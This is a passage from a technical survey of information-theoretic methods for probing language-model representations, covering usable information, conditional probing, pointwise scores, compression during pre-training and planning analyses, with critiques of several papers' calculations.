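$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right],$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no representation. Usable information is the difference:

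$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R).$$

Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The word is a noun if they have the same sign and a verb if they do not. The mutual information between the representation and the part-of-speech tag is 1 bit. But neither number is informative about the tag by itself, and the best linear classifier gives each tag a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear classifier can predict the tag from the sign of the product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

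Computation can therefore create usable information, just as it can create Bayesian mutual information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it explains why turning raw text or pixels into learned features helps. They describe it as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects to that description because the features only make existing information more usable. Both descriptions fit the mathematics, since the inequality is a theorem only about mutual information.

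If the family contains every possible function, the best predictor is the true conditional distribution, and usable information equals mutual information. If the family contains only linear predictors of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. Usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. For example, it is easy to compute an encrypted text from the original but hard to recover the original from the encrypted text.

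Xu and colleagues place one condition on the family, optional ignorance, which requires that a predictor always be allowed to ignore its input. A linear classifier can do so by setting its weights to zero. Usable information is therefore never negative, whereas Bayesian mutual information can be, because it does not assume that the learner has found the best predictor in the family.

Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the sampling error. For typical families, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. This is much better than for certifying high mutual information, where the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the information, but the bound is still loose. With 10,000 examples and probabilities that never fall below 0.7%, one of its two terms is already 0.35 bits at 90% confidence. The other term grows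 with the complexity of the family.

### Giving the baseline to both probes

Researchers usually compare a representation $R$ with a baseline $B$ by training one probe on each and subtracting their scores. If the score is cross-entropy, this ordinary comparison estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)-I_{\mathcal V}(B\to T).$$

In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline. One gets the baseline followed by zeros, and the other gets the baseline followed by the representation. Subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first gives an estimate of

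$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R).$$

The two methods can disagree about whether a representation is worth anything. In the earlier two-word language, *the* is always a determiner, while *love* is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. Imagine a representation that encodes only what the word leaves open. It is +1 when *love* is a noun and −1 when *love* is a verb. For *the*, it is +1 or −1 at random, so it does not reveal that the word is a determiner. These are the bits of uncertainty that remain for the best linear probe:

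| Probe's input | Uncertainty about the tag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| The word | 0.5 |
| The representation | 1.0 |
| Both | 0 |

The representation provides 0.5 bits and the word provides 1 bit, so the ordinary comparison gives −0.5 bits. By this measure, the representation is worse than the baseline. The conditional comparison gives +0.5 bits, because the representation removes all the uncertainty that the word leaves.

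For mutual information, the two comparisons are equal if the baseline is a function of the representation, as in Pimentel and colleagues' gain. They can differ for usable information, because a linear probe might be unable to recover the word from the representation and could therefore learn a great deal from $B$.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless trained one probe on the representation and another on the output of the control function, which is the ordinary comparison. This helps explain the negative gains in languages such as Turkish, since the probe on BERT did not also receive the word. True conditional usable information can't be negative, because a probe that receives both inputs could ignore the representation.

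### Part of speech in the later layers

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer looked better than its second for predicting part of speech only because word identity is easier to extract there. Conditional probing can test this. Hewitt et al. used the model's embedding layer, which ignores context, as the baseline and trained linear probes for five properties of English text: coarse part of speech (17 tags), fine part of speech, dependency labels, named entities and the sentiment of film reviews. For sentiment, the probe received the average of the word vectors in the sentence.

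These are the results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits:

| Property | Ordinary, layer 1 | Ordinary, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

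Coarse part-of-speech information falls from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the layers under the ordinary comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits under the conditional one. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore mostly right for part of speech, though the first layer still has a small advantage.

RoBERTa has twelve contextual layers, so the trend is easier to see. The figures below are differences between the published cross-entropies, in bits, for the best layer and the last one:

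| Property | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, last | Conditional, best | Conditional, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

For coarse part of speech, the measured information beyond the baseline falls by 20% between the best layer and the last under the ordinary comparison, but by less than 4% under the conditional one. Information that depends on context therefore stays accessible almost to the end, while information that the embedding layer already had becomes less accessible. Giving the probe the embedding as well as the representation lowers its cross-entropy by 0.008 bits at layer 4 (from 0.117 to 0.109) and by 0.045 bits at layer 12 (from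 0.161 to 0.116). The identity of the word is evidently harder to extract from the last layer with a linear probe, just as Voita and Titov's probes needed longer codes to memorise random tags in ELMo's upper layers.

Conditioning matters less for dependency labels, where it reduces the loss from 14% to 10%. Hewitt and colleagues report that it does not change the results for named entities or sentiment. Usable information about sentiment peaks at layer 7 and then drops steeply by either measure, so a loss of word identity can't be the main reason.

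Small differences in these tables are not reliable. An extra input cannot make the best probe in the family worse, but at layer 4 the cross-entropy for sentiment rose from 0.545 to 0.549 bits when the probe also received the embedding layer. The training error is therefore at least 0.004 bits in that case. This is half the conditional loss for coarse part of speech, but much smaller than the 0.044-bit loss in the ordinary comparison.

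### Should a researcher restrict the probe?

Pimentel and colleagues reject "artificial constraints" on the probe because they want to estimate mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the data-processing inequality that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. They compare BERT to decryption, which makes a text's information accessible to its reader, and they want to measure the information that BERT makes accessible.

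Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that if a mathematical problem has exactly one correct answer, the question already contains all the information about the answer. Training a model can't increase this mutual information, but it can make the answer easier to compute. They therefore use the theory of usable information to describe what changes between checkpoints of the OLMo language models.

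Pimentel and colleagues also thought that training makes information easier to extract, so they and Hewitt and colleagues disagree mainly about whether to restrict the probe. Hewitt and colleagues regard the restriction as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. In 2019, for example, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed that, after a linear transformation, the squared distances between word vectors reflect the words' distances in a syntax tree. If a probe limited to that formula succeeds, we learn something about the geometry of the representation that we would not learn from a large network that predicted the same trees.

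The choice of family can determine the result. Suppose a representation consists of one number, which is +1 when *love* is a noun or *walk* is a verb, and −1 when *love* is a verb or *walk* is a noun. A linear conditional probe that receives both the number and the word can only add the evidence from the two inputs. It can't use the number differently for each word, so it finds 0 bits. A probe with a suitable hidden layer finds 1 bit. Each result is the correct amount of usable information for its family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which applies the theory to comparing representations, also notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

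Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family of probes is correct, and recommend choosing one for reasons outside the theory. They add that codelength requires this choice too. Codelength measures how much data a probe needs, which usable information does not, and a researcher could combine it with conditional probing.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives a reason to prefer large model families. If a larger family includes a smaller one and both can match the overall frequencies of the labels, the larger family can extract at least as much information, so there is no need to test linear models to measure a dataset's difficulty. This makes sense for that purpose, but the same argument favors ever larger families, up to the family of all functions, where usable information equals mutual information.

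*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* sets a limit on probe complexity by giving the probe the same architecture as the model component that reads the representation. The result is only an upper bound on the information that the component extracts, and nobody knows how close the bound is. For explaining a model's behaviour, matching the component seems a better reason for choosing a probe family than simplicity, but it still doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

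### Usable information in a single example

Ethayarajh and colleagues also defined a version for individual examples, called pointwise usable information. They fine-tune one copy of a model to predict labels $y$ from texts $x$, and another to predict them from an empty string. If $g'$ is the first model and $g$ is the second, the score is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 g'[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

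Suppose there are three equally common labels, so the second model gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the score is 1.43 bits. If the first model gives the correct label only 10%, the score is −1.74 bits, because its prediction is worse than the one made without the text. The average score over the whole distribution is the ordinary usable information, which can't be negative.

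Here the family is BERT with all possible settings of its weights, and the input is the text. The score therefore measures how hard an example is for BERT to learn, not what a frozen representation contains.

Low scores can reveal faulty labels. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical judgements, "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.51 bits with the label "ungrammatical". Ethayarajh and colleagues think the label is probably wrong, because *chew* does not always need an object. Scores for examples in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, had correlations above 0.80 across four models. The correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which contains less usable information for BERT.

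They also found that predictions start to go wrong when scores fall to about 0.5 bits on SNLI, CoLA and another inference dataset, MultiNLI. They regard this as evidence that scores are comparable across datasets. For the two inference datasets, however, the similar thresholds may mostly follow from how the score is calculated. With three equally common labels, a score above 0.58 bits means the model gives the correct label a probability above 50%, so its prediction must be correct. A negative score means that probability is below 1/3, so the prediction must be wrong.

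Removing or shuffling parts of the text shows what the model can use. On SNLI, BERT averaged 1.19 bits of usable information for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Shuffling the words lowered this only to 1.13 bits, so word order made little difference. With only the second sentence, BERT still had 0.57 bits, although the correct label depends on both sentences. This fits earlier evidence that the people who wrote the second sentences left clues to the labels.

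Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional version to a dataset for detecting hate speech. The full posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the labels, and 50 potentially offensive words alone accounted for 0.490 bits. To test whether these words only signaled negative sentiment, they gave BERT the output of a sentiment classifier as a baseline. The words still added 0.482 bits, so almost none of their usable information came from sentiment.

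The original method requires two fine-tuned models. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates the score from examples in a prompt instead. Other researchers have used pointwise scores to evaluate written rationales.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used the measure to study more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and they fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the decisions with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The text predicted the decisions better, but the AI did not necessarily select more products. They acknowledge that fine-tuning a large model may not find the best predictor, so differences in training could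 affect such comparisons. But the regulated text they used as a placebo did not show the same increase.

### Baselines for large language models

In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for information about which words a speaker stresses. They trained probes on the text of audiobook recordings in which software had labelled every word as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B was correct for 66.7% of the words at the best layer and 62.9% at the embedding layer. They conclude that the contextual layers contain information about emphasis beyond the word's identity.

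This is the ordinary comparison, measured in accuracy rather than bits. If the best layer had lost some information about word identity, the difference of 3.8 percentage points would understate what context adds. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also ran a test that comes closer to conditioning. For 948 words that were prominent in some places but not in others, they measured how well each probe distinguished a word's prominent occurrences from its other occurrences, so word identity could not help. The average score was 0.69 for the best layer and 0.52 for the embedding layer, where 0.5 is chance.

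The predictor family affected this result too. With a bidirectional LSTM in place of the linear probe, accuracy was 67.8% at the best layer and 66.5% at the embedding layer, so the difference shrank to 1.3 points. The LSTM reads the whole sentence and can compute much of the contextual information itself. It reached 66.6% even when every word had a random vector. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore base their claims about the model on linear probes.

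A weak baseline can make a representation look more informative than it is. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes predict which ingredients a language model will leave out of a dish. Every probe beats the 65.0% accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. But guessing for each ingredient based on how often the model avoids it is 77.4% accurate, and the best probe is only 6.4 points better than that.

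Conditional probing has no upper reference point, so a low score might mean that the representation adds little or that there was little to add. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this by measuring a floor (what simple inputs can predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). He trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects vary, which the input does not state. When Garg tested the largest transformer on a different kind of data, the conditional gain in $R^2$ from a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gap between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the representation still captured about 95% of it.

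Garg could compute the ceiling exactly for these transformers because he had generated the data himself. For ordinary text, he has to estimate it with a trained predictor. If that predictor is too weak, the ceiling is too low and the representation seems to capture more of the gap than it does. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims: that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and the demographics of their users. He computed a floor from the input text alone and found that some claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others.

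## Information flow across the layers and training of large language models

Some researchers still use Shannon's mutual information, rather than usable information, to track how information changes across a network's layers or during training. This is difficult because mutual information, under its strict definition, hardly ever changes.

A network without built-in randomness computes exactly one representation $R$ for each input $X$. If the input is continuous, $I(X;R)$ is usually infinite. Text is discrete, so the value is finite, but as long as different sentences have different representations, as Nikolaou and colleagues' proof leads us to expect for decoders, nothing about the sentence remains uncertain:

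$$I(X;R)=H(X)-H(X\mid R)=H(X).$$

This is true at every layer, before and after training. To get a value that varies, researchers either treat similar representations as the same or add noise to them, and the result depends on how they do it.

Suppose a layer turns four equally likely sentences into the numbers 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the next layer turns these into 0.02, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.98. If we sort the numbers into bins of width 0.25, the first layer appears to have 2 bits of information about the sentence and the second appears to have 1. With bins of width 0.01, both layers have 2 bits, which is the true value. The estimate from the wide bins falls because some of the numbers have moved closer together, even though the network has lost no information.

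### Word identity under three training objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied how the training objective affects what a token's representation retains. They trained the same six-layer Transformer, with 512 numbers per representation, on the same data with three different objectives. The first version predicted the next word. The second, a masked language model like BERT, restored hidden or replaced words. The third translated English into German, and they examined only its encoder, which reads the English sentence.

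Voita and colleagues collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted their representations at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the cluster and the input word. In the next-word model, this information fell steadily from layer to layer. In the translation model it fell much less, presumably because the part that produces the German requires the exact word. In the masked model it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. They call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. The recovered information must come from the other tokens, since information lost from a whole layer can't reappear in later layers.

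They also measured information about the output, which is the next word for one model and the original word for the masked one. For the masked model, they used only tokens they had replaced with a random word, so that the input and output differed. In both models, information about the input fell with depth while information about the output rose.

The steady fall in the next-word model probably occurs because the clusters in higher layers group words by what tends to follow them. *A* and *the*, for example, might share clusters because similar words follow both. The fall does not prove that the representations lose information about the current word, because if every prompt has its own vector, that vector still determines the word.

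Voita and colleagues checked their findings with a version of canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely one set of vectors matches a linear transformation of another. In the translation model, each layer changed the representations less than the one before. The other two models did not show this steady decrease, which fits the idea that they first encode the context and then build a prediction. The training objective also affected the representations much more than the random starting values did.

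They suggest that these patterns explain why masked models were better starting points for other tasks. A next-word model discards information about the current word and has no access to later words.

### The information plane and the dispute over compression

In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a deep network optimises an information bottleneck during training. Their theory leads to a graph called the information plane, with $I(X;R)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(Y;R)$ on the vertical axis, where $Y$ is the correct output. They predicted that a network would first move up, as it learned about the output, and then left, as it discarded irrelevant information about the input. They expected the second phase, called compression, to help the network generalise.

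Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks with at most 12 neurons per layer. They sorted each neuron's activation into bins.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, describe two objections to this work. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that the compression phase can come from the type of non-linearity in the network. In the example of the four sentences, this could happen if an activation function that flattens out at both ends pushed large values together into the same bin. In the same year, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that a network does not have to compress to generalise.

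A more basic objection is that $I(X;R)$ is constant in a network that keeps its inputs distinct, so any compression that researchers measure must come from how they group the representations or add noise. This compression may still be an interesting geometric property of the network, but it is not a loss of information in Shannon's sense.

Guan and colleagues found that the training curves rose and then fell for an LSTM but not for BERT, so their results did not settle the question for language models.

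### The pre-training of OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models. They chose the OLMo 2 family because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Clustering would have been too slow, since the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers of 5,120 numbers per token, and there were 150 checkpoints to examine. They used a faster method, the soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin had introduced in 2025:

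1. Scale every representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 directions $w_1,\dots,w_{100}$ at random.
3. For each representation $r$, convert its cosine similarity to every direction into probabilities, with $p_i(r)$ proportional to $\exp(\cos(r,w_i)/\varepsilon)$.
4. Average the probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of tokens with a common label, such as all occurrences of *love*, and subtract the weighted average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

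They set $\varepsilon$ according to the number of dimensions, because otherwise wider models would seem to spread their representations more evenly.

We can interpret the result as the mutual information with a noisy summary of the representation. Imagine drawing one of the 100 directions at random, with the probabilities from step 3, and call it $C$. The estimator then calculates

$$I(X;C)=H(C)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(C\mid X=x).$$

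By the data-processing inequality, this estimate can't exceed the true mutual information with the representation. It also can't exceed $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Conklin and colleagues average it over the layers and report it as a fraction of that 6.64-bit maximum. Among the finished models they examined, the highest value for the current token was 0.15, or about 1 bit. Distinguishing 1,000 equally common words takes about 10 bits, so the estimator captures only the coarse arrangement of the representations.

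In the simplest version, $X$ is the current token and $Y$ is the next one. In "they love it", the representation of *love* has the input label *love* and the output label *it*. Wider versions use two, three or four tokens on each side, since any given longer context occurs too rarely to count. The text was 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages.

Conklin and colleagues call the information about $X$ complexity and the information about $Y$ expressivity. They treat equality between the two as the bound on optimal compression, where every bit that a model keeps about its input also helps to predict the output. Their measure of optimality is the ratio

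$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(X;C)}.$$

### What the training paths show

The 7-billion-parameter model followed the predicted path. Its expressivity rose first. Then, about when its loss began to level off, its complexity fell and it moved slowly towards the bound. This second phase took up most of pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

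Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. Results from two other model families complicate this claim. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, resembled the small OLMo model. But a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters seemed to compress better than the small OLMo model, while one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo model. If model size has an effect, it probably depends on the amount of training data.

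The general pattern survived several checks. It appeared with 50 random directions instead of 100, and with two other datasets in place of C4. Another check concerned word frequency. A few words make up a large share of any text, so they could have produced the whole pattern. Conklin and colleagues therefore replaced the expectation, which weights each label by its frequency, with a plain mean over the labels:

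$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_x\big(H(C)-H(C\mid X=x)\big).$$

They found expansion followed by compression with both formulas, so the pattern does not come only from words like *the*. As they point out, the mean is not a true mutual information, and the bound need not apply to it. The mean also overweights rare words, since a word that occurs once counts as much as *the*. When a word occurs only once, $H(C\mid X=x)$ reflects a single vector, so the word looks more informative than it would in a larger sample.

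Saxe and colleagues' objection about non-linearities applies only indirectly. The estimator ignores the length of each vector, so it does not depend on values clustering at the ends of a fixed range, but directions can cluster too. For example, adding the same large vector to every representation is reversible, so it loses no information, yet it would make all the directions almost identical and push the measured information towards zero.

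Bunching of this kind would lower complexity and expressivity together, so it can't fully explain the results when $X$ and $Y$ are single tokens, where complexity fell while expressivity held steady. With three or four tokens of context, both fell, but Conklin and colleagues offer another explanation for this. They suggest that over longer stretches, the text before a point and the text after it are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

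### How optimal is optimal compression?

The bound is less reliable than the paths because it assumes that $X$ is everything the representation depends on. Under that assumption, expressivity can't exceed complexity, by the data-processing inequality. But when $X$ is only the current token, the representation also depends on earlier tokens. In a language where the first two words are independent coin flips and every later word repeats the word two places before it, a representation that stores only the previous word has 1 bit about the next word and none about the current one. Its expressivity therefore exceeds its complexity, so a ratio of 1 between them is not the best a model could do.

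Wider contexts create a different problem, because many sequences of three or four tokens occur only once in a sample. If every label were unique, $H(C\mid X=x)$ and $H(C\mid Y=y)$ would both be the entropy of a single vector's probabilities, so complexity and expressivity would be equal for any model, even an untrained one. Conklin and colleagues found that models came closer to the bound as they included more context, and they used three-token labels to show that finished models from six families cluster along it. At least part of this approach to the bound may therefore come from rare labels. They acknowledge that four-token estimates are noisy. They consider three-token estimates reliable because these begin to converge after about 5,000 samples, but such convergence doesn't rule out an effect of rare labels.

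They also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. These are the rank correlations with the average benchmark score, using single-token labels for the first three:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

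Preference information is the mutual information between the representations and a label for whether human raters preferred or rejected a text. It was the best predictor overall, but Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred texts were often also more correct or relevant. Preference information predicted how well models followed instructions (a correlation of 0.39), but the ratio of expressivity to complexity did not (0.07).

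The correlation of 0.52 is interesting because the measurement used ordinary web text rather than the benchmark questions, but it does not resolve Goldfeld and colleagues' objection. Compression may accompany better performance without causing it, and the 47 models are not independent, because models from one family share data and training methods. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pre-training or which checkpoint to keep. That experiment, which they leave for future work, would be a more direct test.

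### Bidirectional and unidirectional models

Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, compare bidirectional models like BERT with unidirectional ones like GPT-2. They claim that bidirectional models retain more information about both the input and the output. Writing $R^{\to}$ for a left-to-right representation and $R^{\leftarrow}$ for a right-to-left one, their theorem states that

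$$I(X;R^{\to},R^{\leftarrow})\ge I(X;R^{\to}).$$

The inequality holds for any two variables, since adding a second one can't remove information. But it describes two representations placed side by side, roughly as in ELMo, whereas BERT does not contain a copy of GPT-2's representation with something added. If the left-to-right vectors already determine the whole text, both sides equal $H(X)$.

The experiments used six bidirectional and seven unidirectional models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. After fine-tuning each model on a task, Kowsher and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on the representations from every layer, using a method they call FlowNIB. It maximises

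$$\alpha(t)\,\hat I(X;Z)+(1-\alpha(t))\,\hat I(Z;Y),$$

where $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 to 0 as training proceeds. The estimates were higher for the bidirectional models on both counts, and RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, scored above a unidirectional model of 600 million, MobileLLM-600M.

Kowsher and colleagues write that the bidirectional models also performed consistently better on the tasks. This is true for classification, where RoBERTa-base averaged 80.0% and MobileLLM-600M averaged 76.6%. But in regression, MobileLLM-600M had the lower average squared error, 0.193 compared with 0.206 for RoBERTa-base.

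FlowNIB does not use bins, so Saxe and colleagues' objection does not apply to it. Its graphs show fitting followed by compression, but the loss function for its small network first rewards information about the input and then gradually shifts to rewarding information about the output. The language model has finished training before this schedule begins, so the phases seem to describe the small network's response to the schedule and can't count as evidence in the dispute over compression.

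Its estimates have other weaknesses. They come from MINE, so they are not bounds on the true values. Kowsher and colleagues then divide the estimate for the input by the square of the representation's effective dimension, which reflects how many directions carry most of the variance. For the same mutual information, a representation with an effective dimension of 10 scores four times as high as one with 20. Stretching a single direction would change the score but not the mutual information.

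The models also differ in their training data and design. Voita and colleagues held both constant, so their smaller study is better evidence about the effect of the training objective.

### Planning ahead

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the mutual information between different parts of a model's computation. They asked how much the representations of a prompt reveal about the model's state several tokens later, and whether those representations contain information about correct answers the model does not give.

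The representations of one prompt can contain more than half a million numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) to reduce them to a single code. An encoder network turns the representations into one vector, the method replaces that vector with the nearest one in a fixed codebook, and a decoder network is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from the codebook vector. They used 256 codes for prompts and 64 for the final-layer state at a later token, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. They divided each mutual information value by the largest in the same comparison and drew only relative conclusions.

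The codes discard a great deal of information. In one task, the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original representations. If a model always chooses its most probable token, the prompt determines every later state, however distant, so the true mutual information is the full entropy of the later state. A measured value that falls with distance therefore shows that 256 codes describe the near future better than the distant future, not that the prompt's representations contain little information about the distant future.

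They trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar. In the other, the prompt listed the links of a small graph in random order, and the model had to find a path from node 1 to node 2. A correct short answer might be 1, 9, 5, 2, while long answers had six nodes.

For the grammar, the mutual information between the prompt and the later state fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. For short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. For long paths, the information stayed comparatively high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task, and suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal. Training models to predict several tokens at once made little consistent difference.

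Working backwards is a plausible explanation, but a code could also be informative about the second node of a short path just by recording which nodes are listed in the prompt as linked to node 2. To show that a model uses this information as a plan, a researcher would have to change the representations and see whether the later answer changes.

### Alternative paths

Every graph contained two correct paths and at least one decoy, which started at node 1 but never reached node 2. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the prompts that the model answered correctly, and compared the prompt's information about the correct path it had not chosen with its information about a decoy:

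| Task | Training | Alternative ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the codes distinguish the unused correct path from a decoy of the same length that also appears in the prompt. This comparison is better evidence than the horizon curves because it includes a control. An untrained network would be a useful second control, since correct paths already differ from decoys in the prompt, where only the correct paths have links that include node 2.

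Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also conclude that information about the alternative weakens as paths get longer. Their figures can't support this, because they measured short and long paths differently. They gave each short path a single code, but for long paths they averaged the mutual information over the individual nodes.

### Problems with the calculations

To validate the codes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues created pairs of variables with known mutual information, attached a set of representations to each value, and checked whether the codes ranked the pairs in the right order. The codes did so at every codebook size, but any fixed assignment of codes would pass this test. In each pair, the second variable matches the first with some probability and is otherwise random, and raising that probability can never lower the mutual information between their codes, even if the codes are arbitrary.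 It is more reassuring that larger codebooks brought the estimates closer to the true values.

Counting pairs also introduces a bias. Two unrelated codes will almost never look perfectly unrelated in a finite sample, so the estimate tends to be too high, by about

$$\frac{(K_1-1)(K_2-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

for $N$ samples and codebooks of size $K_1$ and $K_2$. With 256 and 64 codes and 100,000 samples, this is 0.12 bits. The paper's appendix gives the bias the wrong sign, so its proposed correction would double the error instead of removing it. The uncorrected bias can make distant tokens look more predictable than they are. It should pull the ratios for alternative paths towards 1, so it does not explain why they are above 1.

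A further error affects an experiment on ordinary web text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the state that decides the next token, $D$, shared the most information with the last layers and the 16 most recent positions. They then asked how much the first 15 of those positions, $A$, add to the last one, $B$. The correct formula is

$$I(A;D\mid B)=I(A,B;D)-I(B;D),$$

but they subtracted an estimate of $I(A;D)$, which gives $I(B;D\mid A)$, the information that the last position adds to the other 15. They obtained about 0.3 on their normalised scale, well below the value for all 16 positions together, and concluded that most of the information comes from the last position. Taken at face value, their result suggests the opposite: the 15 earlier positions already provide most of it.

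## How consistent and flexible the methods are

Jiang and colleagues write that information-theoretic methods "provide consistent and flexible explanations", in contrast to gradients and probes. The claim covers methods that have little in common apart from their units:

| Method | Variables compared | Bound on their mutual information | What the user chooses | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
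| Noise on the input words (Guan and colleagues) | A word and a layer's representation | Neither | Layer, $\lambda$ | Run it on altered embeddings, usually with gradients |
| Noise bottleneck (Jiang and colleagues) | A representation and its noisy copy | Upper, on average | Layer, $\beta$ | Insert noise inside it, with gradients |
| Word selection (Chen and colleagues) | Selected words and the model's output | Lower | Number of words, selecting network | Outputs only |
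| Probing by cross-entropy (Pimentel and colleagues) | A representation and a label | Lower, but neither for the gain | Probes to try, control function | Read representations |
| Codelength (Voita and Titov) | A representation and a label | Lower, from the bits saved | Probe, training, prior or blocks | Read representations |
| Bayesian mutual information (Pimentel and Cotterell) | A representation and a label | Lower, under a condition on the agent's beliefs | Predictors, prior, amount of data | Read representations |
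| Conditional probing (Hewitt and colleagues) | A representation and a label, given a baseline | Neither | Predictors, baseline | Read representations |
| Clusters, codes or soft groups (Voita, Ustaomeroglu, Conklin and their colleagues) | A representation and a token, or two representations | Lower, apart from sampling error | Number and kind of groups | Read representations |
| MINE (Hou and Sachan) | A representation and a vector for a word's place in a graph | Neither | Scoring network, its training | Read representations |

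When an estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, a difference between two layers' estimates may come entirely from error. Pimentel and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on their gain, but each bound includes one probe's KL error, which nobody can measure.

### Equitability

Guan and colleagues base their claim of consistency on equitability, a term David Reshef and colleagues introduced for the property of giving "similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different types". Reshef and colleagues proposed the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which tries many ways of sorting the data into a grid and keeps the highest mutual information relative to the number of rows or columns.

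Kinney and Atwal (2013) show in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* that no useful measure can meet this requirement exactly if $R^2$ defines the noise. The same data can fit both "$y$ is $x$ plus noise" and "$y$ is some other function of $x$ plus different noise". These descriptions have different values of $R^2$, but a measure computed from $x$ and $y$ can have only one value.

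They propose a weaker requirement, self-equitability:

$$D(x;y)=D(f(x);y)\quad\text{whenever } y \text{ depends on } x \text{ only through } f(x).$$

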